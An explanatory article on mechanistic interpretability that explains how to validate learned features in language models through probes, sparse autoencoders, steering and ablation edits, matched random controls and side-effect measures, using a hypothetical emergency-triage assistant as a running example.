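# Validating learned model features by intervention, and carrying them to settings without ground truth

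## What is a learned feature, and what would make it valid?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Engineers choose the training procedure, but training sets the model's billions of internal numbers, so the engineers don't know in any detail what the model has learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by studying the computations inside the network. Much of the work is a search for features, which are patterns in the internal numbers that seem to stand for something a person would recognise, such as a hostile film review, a false statement or a sick patient. Researchers can edit a candidate feature while the network runs and watch what happens to the output.

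If editing a feature changes the network's output, that does not necessarily show that the network relies on the feature when it runs unedited. People most want to rely on features in settings without ground truth, where the features are also hardest to check.

Suppose an emergency department uses a triage assistant, a language model that takes the nurse's arrival note and outputs "see now", "see within the hour" or "can wait". Researchers find a pattern in the model's internal numbers that is strong on the note "crushing chest pain, sweating, blood pressure 85 over 50" and weak on "twisted ankle, walking normally". They name it "patient in danger". The hospital wants an alarm that sounds whenever the pattern is strong but the assistant outputs "can wait". Whether that is sensible depends on what kind of thing the pattern is.

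### Activations and directions

The model cuts a note into short pieces of text, assigns each piece a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. An activation is the list at one layer and one position; in real models it holds thousands of numbers. Each layer reads from a running activation, the residual stream, and adds to it. Writing h(ℓ) for the activation after layer ℓ,

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + A(ℓ) + M(ℓ)

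Here A(ℓ) is the output of the layer's attention block, which moves information between positions, and M(ℓ) is the output of its multilayer perceptron, which transforms the information at a single position. The activation at any depth is therefore the starting list plus everything the earlier blocks have added. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this additivity as central because it lets researchers split a computation into separate contributions.

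Most of the numbers in the list don't have a single meaning, because single units respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis, since units with mixed meanings can also arise when there are enough units for each feature to have its own.

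So researchers look for directions instead of units. A direction is a list of numbers as long as the activation, and the strength of a feature along it is the sum of the products of matching entries. For example, if the activation had only three numbers, the chest-pain note might give h = (3, 4, 1). If the candidate danger direction is d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the strength is 0.6×3 + 0.8×4 + 0×1 = 5. An ankle note with h = (1, 0, 4) gives 0.6. This doesn't mean that the first patient is in eight times as much danger. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly cautions against reading a larger value as more of the concept.

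Looking for features among directions assumes the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version is false because GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak version is close to unfalsifiable, and Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a linear feature is definite only if it specifies a model, a location in the model, a definition of the feature and a dataset.

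How well a classifier can recover a feature can depend on how the feature is defined. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers classified each piece with 62–75% accuracy when the labels were "black" and "white", and with 99% accuracy when the labels were "mine" and "yours". "In danger" can also be defined in several ways (likely to die today, likely to need intensive care, worrying to an experienced nurse), and there is no reason to expect them all to yield the same direction, or any direction.

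Usage of the word "feature" also varies. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) want interpretability research to state its claims in the language of causal inference. They count any subspace of the representation as a feature and treat its meaning as an open empirical question. The looser usage works better for validation, because under the stricter one every feature would pass the test by definition. Here, a feature is a direction or small set of directions that someone proposes as representing a concept.

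### Two ways of finding a candidate

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. They collect notes that clinicians have marked as "danger" or "no danger", record the activation h for each, and fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) is close to 1 for danger and close to 0 otherwise. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and w·h is the same multiply-and-add as before, so w is a direction. Probes take little compute to train and are often accurate, but they can be accurate for bad reasons. Joshi and colleagues cite an experiment in which probes scored well even on randomly assigned labels with no linguistic content, presumably by memorising them.

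A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns the activation h into a list of latent values z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ:

z = ReLU(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

E and D are tables of learned weights, b and c are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the value of one latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's direction. (Some papers lay the table on its side and speak of rows; *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also explains why the decoder's directions, and not the encoder's, are the natural choice for the feature itself: they are what builds the activation back up.) In the classic version, training minimises

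‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction. The other term penalises having many or large latent values, and λ sets the balance between the two.

For the earlier activation h = (3, 4, 1), suppose the dictionary has four directions: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and the danger direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Two sets of latent values reconstruct h exactly. The first, z = (3, 4, 1, 0), has three active latents and a penalty of 8λ. The second, z = (0, 0, 1, 5), gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 1), with two active latents and a penalty of 6λ. Training favours the second because its penalty is lower. The label "danger", which this calculation does not use, is added afterwards by a person or another language model that looks through the texts on which the fourth latent is most active and writes down what they seem to share.

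There are other reasons to be wary of treating the dictionary as a list of what the network contains. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an SAE on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of its features reappear. They also describe absorption, in which a general latent doesn't fire because a more specific one has taken over part of its direction. For example, a latent for "starts with S" may not fire on the word "short" when a "short" latent does. Similarly, a general danger latent could stay at zero on stroke notes because the dictionary also has a latent for stroke. That would be a serious failure for an alarm, but it might barely change average accuracy. Barez and colleagues suggest that a supervised method such as a probe may be more reliable when researchers already know which concept they want.

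The two methods can check each other. Since h is roughly a sum of latent values times directions, a probe's score is roughly a sum with one term per latent: w·h ≈ Σ zᵢ(w·dᵢ). *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses this expansion to work out which latents contribute to a probe's score. A danger probe with w = (1, 0, 0.5) gives the chest-pain note a score of 3.5, of which 3 comes from the danger latent and 0.5 from the third latent. If the third latent turns out to respond to "arrived by ambulance", the probe's success depends partly on how patients arrived.

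### Causal work and the right name

A feature is valid in one sense if it is causal, meaning that the assistant's output depends on it, and in another sense if its name fits what it tracks. A feature can be valid in either sense without being valid in the other.

Suppose the feature follows alarming vocabulary instead of danger. It would be strong on "no chest pain, no breathlessness, denies collapse" and weak on a stoical patient's "feels a bit off". The assistant might still rely on it heavily, in which case the feature would affect the urgency level but be misnamed. Or suppose the feature tracks danger very well, but the network computes the urgency level by another route. Editing the feature would then not repair the assistant, even though its name is right. The hospital's alarm could still work, because it only needs the feature to track danger. Whether the feature's name or its causal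 role matters more depends on what the feature is used for.

Features are easily misnamed, as the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) illustrates. Joshi and colleagues explain that looking harder at the same examples may not help, because a label is relative to the set of inputs that researchers compared. If the honest texts in that set are also formal, researchers cannot use them to distinguish an honesty feature from a formality feature. Similarly, triage notes on endangered patients may simply be longer, so a feature that seems to track danger could be tracking length. Scoring names automatically offers little protection, since Joshi and colleagues cite work in which such scores were high on random structure.

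Labels also vary between experts. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026), written for clinicians, describes a hypothetical latent that fires on "chest pain", "ST segment" (a stretch of the heart tracing) and "troponin" (a blood marker of heart damage). One physician could reasonably label it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". These are different diagnoses, and the activations don't determine which label is right.

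*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that the texts that activate an SAE latent can show what it appears to represent, but not how a change to it will spread through later layers. Editing the latent helps with both questions if researchers also check outputs other than the target. Barez and colleagues ask for specificity, where an edit should change behaviour connected with the named concept and leave other behaviour alone. If raising "patient in danger" also makes the assistant report an ankle fracture, something is wrong with the name or the edit.

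### Four claims, three levels of evidence

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) distinguishes four claims that researchers often confuse: association, control, sufficiency and use. They correspond fairly well to an older scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted causal questions into three levels. Observation concerns what goes with what, such as whether notes with a high danger value tend to receive "see now". Intervention concerns what happens when someone sets a value, such as whether "see now" becomes more common when researchers raise the danger value across a thousand notes. A counterfactual concerns one case that has already happened, such as whether a patient's note that produced "can wait" would have produced "see now" had the danger value been higher. Joshi and colleagues apply the scheme to interpretability with the rule that evidence from one level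 does not justify claims at the next.

| Claim | What it says of "patient in danger" | Pearl's level | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Its value is higher on notes about endangered patients | Observation | Whether the output depends on it at all |
| Control | Editing it changes the urgency level | Intervention | Whether unedited runs work this way |
| Sufficiency | Values it takes on real notes are enough to reproduce the urgent output | Intervention | Whether the assistant could get there without it |
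| Use | The assistant depends on it when processing real notes | Intervention on average; counterfactual for a single note | Whether the name, or the output, is right |

Observing that the danger value and the urgency level rise together shows only a correlation, so testing whether one causes the other requires intervention. Some earlier computation, perhaps one that registers arrival by ambulance, could raise both without any link between them.

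Controlling the output through a feature may not establish the two stronger claims, sufficiency and use, if the edit takes the feature outside its natural range, the values it has on ordinary, unedited inputs. Suppose the danger value runs from 0 to 8 on real notes. Setting it to 60 may force "see now" every time, but an edit that large can push later layers into states they never otherwise enter, through pathways the model does not ordinarily use. Che and Li therefore test sufficiency and use only with values from natural inputs, copying the value from an urgent note into a matched calm one and vice versa. They call a feature sufficient if its natural values reproduce the behaviour inside an otherwise normal run. The survey by Barez and colleagues uses the same word for a slightly different property, which researchers formally test by replacing everything outside the feature with reference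 values and measuring how much of the behaviour survives.

Pearl's scheme fits networks least well at its top level, counterfactuals. Joshi and colleagues hold that claiming a particular output needed a particular feature requires a model of what stays fixed during the edit, even though researchers can rerun a network, unlike a patient, on the identical input with one thing changed. Later layers recompute in response to the edit. The paper also classifies interchange, the copying of values between inputs, inconsistently. Its annotation guide lists a form of interchange as interventional evidence, while its checklist for practitioners lists interchange as counterfactual. It seems safest to treat tests of use as interventional evidence about an average over inputs, and to require further argument for conclusions about single cases.

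### How often claims outrun their evidence

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot audit of how closely published wording follows this scheme. They gave each of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers two levels, one for what the method can establish and one for what the wording asserts, and counted a gap when the second was higher. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 had a gap (53.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 44% to 63%). In 76 of these, the wording was one level too high, typically because the paper described an intervention as having found "the circuit" for a behaviour. In the other 23 it was two levels too high, as when a paper reports a probing result as showing that the model "encodes" something. The rate was about 53% both inside and outside abstracts, so the limited space in abstracts does not explain the gaps.

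That figure is rough because language models did the annotating, with human oversight. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 produced the reference labels, and seven models, including Opus 4.5, then repeated the classification from a fixed prompt. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the seven reached 0.66 on the level of the method and 0.56 on the level of the claim, which was below the 0.6 threshold the team had set in advance. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the annotator. Agreement on how confident to be in each judgment was 0.11, close to chance, so the reference annotator's lower confidence on claims with larger gaps may reflect that one model more than the difficulty of the claims.

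The audit's result also depends on how ordinary verbs are interpreted. When the team stopped counting gaps that rested only on a definite article or a conventional verb, the rate fell to 47%. The annotation guide treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the practitioners' checklist classes "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, which is how many researchers use the word. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the audit as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable, and one strongly worded paper in their sample had held up in several independent replications. The audit does give readers a reason to check whether a claim such as "the model represents danger" rests on a probe, a steering run or an exchange of natural values.

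### Which answers are missing

Even when a feature passes every causal test, the results only show something about the assistant, not whether the patient was in danger. Checking that requires ground truth, a trusted record of the right answer against which someone can score a feature or an output.

A concept label records whether the concept in the feature's name is present in an input. For the triage feature, it records whether the patient was in danger when the nurse wrote the note. Measuring how well the feature is associated with its concept requires these labels. A common score is the AUROC, the chance that a random endangered patient's note gets a higher feature value than a random safe patient's, with 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect ranking. Outcome labels, which are easy to confuse with concept labels, are used to score the assistant. They record whether the model's answer or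 decision was right, in this case whether "can wait" was the correct urgency level.

The danger feature may be correctly high on a note for which the assistant wrongly outputs "can wait", which is the case the hospital's alarm is for. A patient may also be in no danger and still belong at the front of the queue, for example because of a contagious rash in a crowded waiting room. A high AUROC for the feature therefore does not directly measure how often the assistant is right. Metzger and colleagues make the same point about latents for fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart. Their presence can give context to a model's output of acute heart failure and raise suspicion of the condition, but it does not establish that the output is correct or safe.

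Either kind of label can be missing because the answer is not yet known or because it is disputed. If a patient goes home on Tuesday and comes back on Friday with sepsis, nobody could have used the record to score the note on Tuesday evening, but waiting can supply the missing answer. In a disputed case, two senior physicians read the same chart and disagree about whether the patient was in danger. Neither waiting nor further tests will settle this, because they have different thresholds for what counts as danger.

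Sometimes nobody could ever observe the answer. Suppose the assistant outputs "see now", the team treats the patient within minutes, and the patient recovers. Researchers can edit the feature and run the same note through the model again, but they can't find out whether the patient would have collapsed in the waiting room.

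## How is a feature edited, and what must be measured?

Rerunning a model on a triage note with one internal value changed takes seconds, but the result depends on the type and size of the edit and what it is compared with. Two teams that both report "steering" a feature may have made quite different edits.

### The edits

The common edits all move an activation h along the feature's direction d, which here has length 1. Steering adds the same multiple of d on every input:

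h′ = h + αd

A positive α raises the feature and a negative α lowers it. Clamping holds an SAE latent at a chosen value v, whatever the input. If the latent's present value is z, the activation has to move by the difference:

h′ = h + (v − z)d

Zero ablation is clamping with v = 0. Mean ablation is clamping with v = z̄, the latent's average value over some dataset. Projecting a direction out needs no SAE, so it also works for a probe. It takes away everything the activation has along d:

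h′ = h − (h·d)d

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, centres this edit on the average activation μ, which gives h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d)d. Every input is then left with the average amount of the feature instead of none. For a probe direction, this is usually safer, because zero strength has no special meaning there and ordinary activations may all lie far from it.

The two toy notes, chest pain at h = (3, 4, 1) and ankle at (1, 0, 4), show how the edits differ along the danger direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose the danger latent is 5 on the chest pain note, 0 on the ankle note, and 2 on average over all notes.

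| Edit | Chest-pain note becomes | Ankle note becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with α = 3 | (4.8, 6.4, 1) | (2.8, 2.4, 4) |
| Clamping the latent at 8 | (4.8, 6.4, 1) | (5.8, 6.4, 4) |
| Zero ablation | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 4), unchanged |
| Mean ablation | (1.2, 1.6, 1) | (2.2, 1.6, 4) |
| Projecting out, uncentred | (0, 0, 1) | (0.64, −0.48, 4) |

Steering and clamping give the same result on the first note but different results on the second. Mean ablation adds danger to the ankle note, although its name suggests removal. Projection changes the ankle note even though the latent is off, because the activation still has a component of 0.6 along d. Zeroing the latent would leave that component in place. If a stroke latent has absorbed the danger direction on stroke notes, for example, zeroing the general danger latent there does nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that danger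 doesn't matter to the assistant.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

The clamping formula holds only if researchers keep the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, e = h − ĥ. Suppose the SAE reconstructs the chest-pain activation as (3, 4, 0.4), so that e = (0, 0, 0.6). Zeroing the danger latent and passing on only the decoded result gives (0, 0, 0.4). If the third entry encodes "arrived by ambulance", the edit also removes more than half of that signal. Without e, even clamping the latent at its original value of 5 would alter the activation, when it should change nothing. Adding e to the edited result gives (0, 0, 1), so the edit removes only the danger latent's contribution.

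*Steering LLMs?* and *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) both compute e before the edit and restore it afterwards. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) avoids the problem by adding the latent's decoder direction directly to the activation, so nothing passes through the SAE. A team that does pass on the decoded activation should at least run the model once with the SAE in place and no edit, to measure how much the SAE alone changes the urgency level.

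Edit strengths are hard to compare across papers because researchers scale α differently, so α alone doesn't give the size of the edit. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, scale their direction to 5% of the average activation's length, so α = 5 adds a vector a quarter of that length. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, multiply α by the latent's largest recorded value, so α = 5 means five times that maximum. Srivastav multiplies α by the average gap between two languages along the direction. Feldman and colleagues scale the edit with the length of each activation, which makes layers and models easier to compare.

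### Settling the test beforehand

A test starts with a written prediction. For the danger feature, it might be that raising the feature moves missed cases up at least one urgency level, lowering it moves correct "see now" notes down, and neither changes the assistant's list of the patient's medicines. The prediction should also state what would count as failure, because generated text varies so much that someone can nearly always find a change that seems to fit the label.

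Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, applied such a rule in their search for latents that switch the model from one coherent style to another. They registered three conditions in advance. At some strength, the wording that the label predicts had to fall at least 30 points below its peak, fewer than 10% of the outputs could be broken, and the text had to be less than twice as improbable as usual under the unedited model (measured by average log-probability per token). They reported that their own leading example failed the rule, and they found no further coherent switch in a screen of 50 latents.

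Researchers should choose the layer, token positions and strength of an edit on development data that they do not reuse for the result. If a team tries every combination and reports the best one on the same prompts, some of the measured success comes from a lucky choice. Srivastav's sweeps of a 24-layer Qwen model show how much room there is for this. Steering from English to Chinese worked mainly in layers 17 to 23, with a dip near layer 12, while steering from English to Spanish worked well around layers 5–7 and 17–21. Token positions add more options, since researchers can edit the prompt's last token, the tokens the model generates, or both.

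Cho and colleagues fitted their direction on 200 questions and evaluated it on 617 others. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) split 100 items in half. It also included a run at α = 0, which catches differences between the software that produced the original answers and the software that runs the edits.

### Strength curves and steering grids

Testing an edit at one strength is rarely enough. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) tests steering a model to ask seven particular kinds of question. The target score rose with strength for all seven, but fluency and formatting got worse at large strengths. A test at only one strength could therefore suggest either that steering works or that it breaks the model.

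The curve can also contradict the feature's name. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a latent in Qwen3-1.7B that they had labelled "AI self-disclaimer", because it was most active on text like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the label describes what the latent does, adding more of it should produce at least as many disclaimers. They asked the model about its own nature, with 96 answers at each strength. (For scale, the model's activations at that layer have an average length of about 1,577.)

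| Strength added | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers containing a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers flagged as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

The disclaimers disappear at −1000, but they also disappear at positive values, and at +500 the model talks about being "deep in contemplation and introspection". A team that tested only −1000 would have concluded that the label was confirmed.

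Part of that is damage to the output. By the paper's measure, only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of recycled phrases, compared with 89 at zero, although the standard detector flagged none of the answers at +500. A latent with a similar label in Gemma-2-2B gives a cleaner example of an unexpected effect. At −200, disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1% and answers in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%, while vocabulary stayed as varied as before. Another Qwen latent showed a similar rise and fall in its target words, but 88.9% of its outputs at the top strength were word loops or nonsense, so the fall there was only a result of the output breaking down.

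Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen call the full layout a steering grid. Its columns are strengths, and its rows are a single latent, several latents together, and random directions. The joint row can reveal effects that single edits miss. Suppressing any one of three latents connected with philosophical vocabulary at −500 left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. Suppressing all three at −500 sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe, with placeholder codes in place of the ingredients. The summed push was almost as large as a single push of −1000, so the fair comparison is with single edits at that strength. The placeholder pattern appeared in 7 of 72 outputs from the joint edit and 1 of 90 from the single edits. Five other triples of matched size, chosen as unrelated to philosophy, produced it in none of 360 outputs, though several damaged the text in other ways. The counts are small,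 but a null result from ablating one latent evidently doesn't rule out that its neighbours compensated.

Some teams use the curve to select features. Zhang and colleagues keep only latents whose behavioural effect moves steadily in one direction as α goes from −5 to 5. Feldman and colleagues reward a proportional response and multiply that score by a coherence rating, which favours middle layers (in Gemma-2-9B, the proportionality score averages 0.44 in the early layer, 1.71 in the middle layer and 0.92 in the late layer). The proportionality score measures how closely the activations align with the latent's direction. As written, it uses the edited activations, so it may partly measure the edit itself. Selecting for smooth curves is sensible for someone who wants a reliable way to control the model, but it will also discard latents whose labels are wrong in interesting ways, so a validation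 study should report how many latents it dropped.

### Matched controls

Any sufficiently large edit changes a model's output. A matched control applies an edit of the same size at the same place, along a direction that has nothing to do with the concept. If r is a random direction of length 1 and the real edit moved the activation by Δh, the control is

h′ = h + ‖Δh‖r

Srivastav's language axis clearly passes this test. At layer 18 with α = 5, steering towards Chinese made 99.4% of the generated characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for the matched random edit. Steering in the other direction cut the Chinese share from 89.0% to 0.1%, while the random edit only reduced it to 86.6%.

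The correctness direction of Cho and colleagues is a more typical result. They trained a probe to separate right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and steered Qwen2-7B along the probe's direction. The error rate fell from 0.61 at α = −5 to 0.56 unedited and 0.52 at α = +5, a swing of 9.1 points in the intended direction. A random direction gave a swing of −0.8 points, and the same random direction made perpendicular to the learned one gave −0.3.

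That is decent evidence that the direction matters, but less than half of the swing is improvement over the unedited model. The rest is the model getting worse when pushed the other way. The two controls are nearly the same test, because in thousands of dimensions a random direction is already almost perpendicular to the one being tested. The scoring compares the words in each answer with those in reference answers. When the team checked this method against a language-model judge on 300 free-form answers, the two agreed poorly. Treating the two ends of the sweep as independent samples of 617 answers gives a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. The Qwen result exceeds that. Across five further models the effect ranged from +2.8 to +10.0 points, and the smallest, in Gemma-2-2B, falls within the margin. The 7.3 points of "specificity" reported for Gemma come mostly from the control,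 which moved by −4.5 points.

Random directions can also change a model's behaviour, and a single one is a weak control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction shifted the target behaviour by −6.6 and −7.8 points at the two highest strengths. The learned direction still differed from it by 18 to 34 points at those strengths, so the conclusion still held, but comparing the learned direction only with the unedited model would have misstated the size of the effect.

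A random direction can also be too weak a control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a direction for one task with equally long directions of other kinds. In Llama, the target direction had a normalised effect of 0.824, and none of the four alternatives exceeded 0.085. In Qwen, the target direction scored 0.544 and the random one 0.175, which would normally count as a pass, but three structured comparison directions scored higher than the target, between 0.612 and 0.665. An equivalent test for the danger feature would steer along directions for "elderly patient" or "long note" and check whether they produce "see now" as often as the danger direction does.

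*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests contrastive activation addition against progressively harder controls. In this method, the direction is the average activation on examples of a behaviour minus the average on counterexamples. One control matches the length of the edit. Another uses the same examples but shuffles their labels before computing the direction, so the labels no longer identify the behaviour. A third matches how much the edit changes the model's output on unrelated prompts. This one seems the most useful, since vectors of the same length can disrupt the model by very different amounts. Across 109 combinations of settings, the real directions gained 0.124 on held-out data (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144), while all three controls stayed near zero.

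None of these controls can detect an effect that comes from the answer format. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering with five random directions and found an average standardised effect of 4.94 under the original encoding of the answers and 0.00 when the encoding was reversed. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* found that unedited models followed a new assignment of output labels, but the steering effect did not reverse with it. If the triage assistant outputs 1, 2 or 3, a "danger" edit may only be making the digit 1 more likely. Repeating the test with the codes swapped would show whether this is happening.

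### Side effects and lost ability

The target score must be reported with measures of what else the edit changes, taken on the same held-out inputs. Any single measure can miss damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings where the usual checks for loops and very short outputs reported 0% broken text, although vocabulary variety had fallen to about a third of normal. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that a standard instruction-following score missed the early loss of coherence, and that perplexity (how surprising the text is to a language model) did not fully track it.

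Accuracy on an unrelated test can reveal damage that the target score doesn't. Srivastav gave Qwen3.5-2B 200 easy science questions while steering its reasoning into Chinese. Unedited, the model answered 92.0% correctly. Moderate steering put 98.0% of the reasoning into Chinese and cut accuracy to 80.5%. Strong steering had the best target score, 100% Chinese, but 0% accuracy, because no output contained a valid final answer. With moderate steering, 174 of the outputs had a valid answer and 92.5% of those were right, so most of the loss was due to formatting. The distinction between invalid and wrong answers matters for a triage assistant, because a hospital can automatically detect a missing urgency level but not a wrong one.

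Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured a larger drop in performance. They tested Goodfire's Auto Steer, a tool that turns a description such as "be humorous" into edits of several SAE latents. They compared it with asking for the style in the prompt, using 171 exam questions and 14 styles.

| Model and method | Style score (0–5) | Coherence (1–5) | Accuracy |
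|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, no style requested | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama-8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama-8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama-70B, no style requested | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama-70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama-70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting strikes the best balance between style and accuracy. The loss of ability under Auto Steer is real and large, but prompting raised the style score by only 0.02 on the 70B model, and a method that changes almost nothing will preserve accuracy. A fairer comparison would match the two methods on how much style they achieve. The team also counted missing answers as wrong and ran no random edits of equal size, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from these particular latents and how much from pushing the model hard in any direction.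 The loss also varied by style. On the smaller model, accuracy fell to 24.7% when the edit aimed at "educational" answers but stayed near 61% for "concise" ones.

### Comparison with plain prompting

The best-known comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which steered two Gemma-2 models towards each of 500 concepts. A language model gave every output three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them gives zero overall. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and evaluated it on the other half. Prompting averaged 0.894, LoRA (which fine-tunes a small number of added parameters) 0.615, difference-of-means directions 0.239 and SAE latents 0.165. Larger strengths lowered the instruction score for every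 steering method.

Later work has narrowed the gap without clearly closing it. *Steering LLMs?* matched latents to concepts using the topic tags on Stack Exchange forums instead of automatic descriptions, and its latents scored close to LoRA but below prompting. When it reran randomly chosen latents with their old labels, they scored about as low as Wu and colleagues had reported, so the better labels and choice of latents probably explain most of the gain. The paper still describes steering as "controlled damage". *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combined eleven measures of side effects and found no activation-steering method that beat prompting on the trade-off overall, although some weak edits slightly improved unrelated scores.

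Measured only by its effect on the target behaviour, steering sometimes does better than prompting. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* reports higher target scores for steering than for prompt instructions on most of its seven kinds of question. In Srivastav's English-to-Chinese test, prompting succeeded 83% of the time, steering 90% and both together 95%. Someone who just wants to change a model's behaviour should probably still try a prompt first. When the goal is to validate a feature, a worse result than prompting is only weak evidence against the feature, because models are trained extensively to follow instructions and a weaker effect can still be specific to the feature. Comparing the feature with matched controls tests that specificity much more directly.

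### A worked test on missed cases

Suppose the hospital collects 40 missed cases, which are notes the assistant marked "can wait" for patients who turned out to be in danger. The researchers choose the layer and edit strength using other notes, then raise the danger feature and rerun the 40. The assistant now gives 14 of them (35%) a higher urgency level. A random edit of equal size does the same for 9 (22.5%). Most of the apparent success would therefore come from any edit of that size, and only the difference of five notes (12.5 percentage points) is specific to the feature.

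A difference of five notes could be due to chance. Suppose both edits corrected the same 6 notes, the danger edit alone corrected 8, and the random edit alone corrected 3. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +28 points, and an exact test on the 11 notes where the edits disagreed would give p = 0.23. With 400 missed cases and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to roughly 7 to 18 points. The random direction might also have been unusual, so the researchers should test more of them. If the danger direction were no different from the random ones, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5%, of beating all of 20 random directions.

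The researchers also run the edits on 200 notes where "can wait" was right, because an edit that turned every note into "see now" would correct all 40 missed cases. The danger edit wrongly changes 22 of the 200 to "see now" (11%), and the random edit wrongly changes 12 (6%). Among 1,000 "can wait" notes that include 20 missed cases, the danger edit would catch 7 of the missed cases and move about 108 other patients up the queue unnecessarily. Whether that is acceptable depends on how crowded the department is.

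Another comparison takes little extra work. The hospital could leave the activations alone and lower the score at which the assistant outputs a higher urgency level until that also produces 22 false alarms in the 200 notes. If this also corrects 14 of the 40 missed cases, the edit is no better than a threshold change at picking out endangered patients.

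## Does a feature that tracks a concept also change the output when edited?

Editing a feature that tracks a concept often doesn't change the output. The tests described so far start from a feature already chosen, but an SAE dictionary can contain more than 100,000 latents, too many to test with a full set of controls. Researchers therefore usually rank latents by their association with the concept, for example by how well each one separates endangered patients' notes from the rest, and edit only the top few. This works only if the latents that best detect the concept also have the largest effects on the output.

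### Detection without control

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2-2B on questions about real things and questions about invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. The model made up answers to about 70% of the invented questions. A linear probe on its activations separated invented from real questions with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onward. The direction given by the difference between the two groups' average activations separated them equally well, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less and fabricate more. One SAE latent was active on 88% of the invented questions and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by a factor of up to 50 did not change how often the model refused.

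In the same model, a single direction both detected a simpler behaviour and changed it. When asked for JSON, a data format, the model always wrapped its answer in formatting marks. Adding the direction removed the wrapping on every test query, while none of 100 random directions did.

Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a detecting direction and a controlling one doesn't show which case applies. For the invented questions, the cosine between the two was 0.12 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). But a direction computed from wrapped and unwrapped answers is also nearly perpendicular to the one that controls wrapping. Two directions that both detected invented names almost perfectly had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other, so there is no single detecting direction to measure from. The small positive value of 0.12 may also mean little, because both directions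 come from short lists of opening words, and both lists promote "I" and demote "The".

Editing the model with the detecting direction, turned 15° towards the refusal direction, raised refusals on subtle invented questions from 13% in the unedited model to 60%. The rotation itself may have added little, because in an earlier trial on 20 invented questions, the unrotated direction produced 17 refusals and the rotated one 18.

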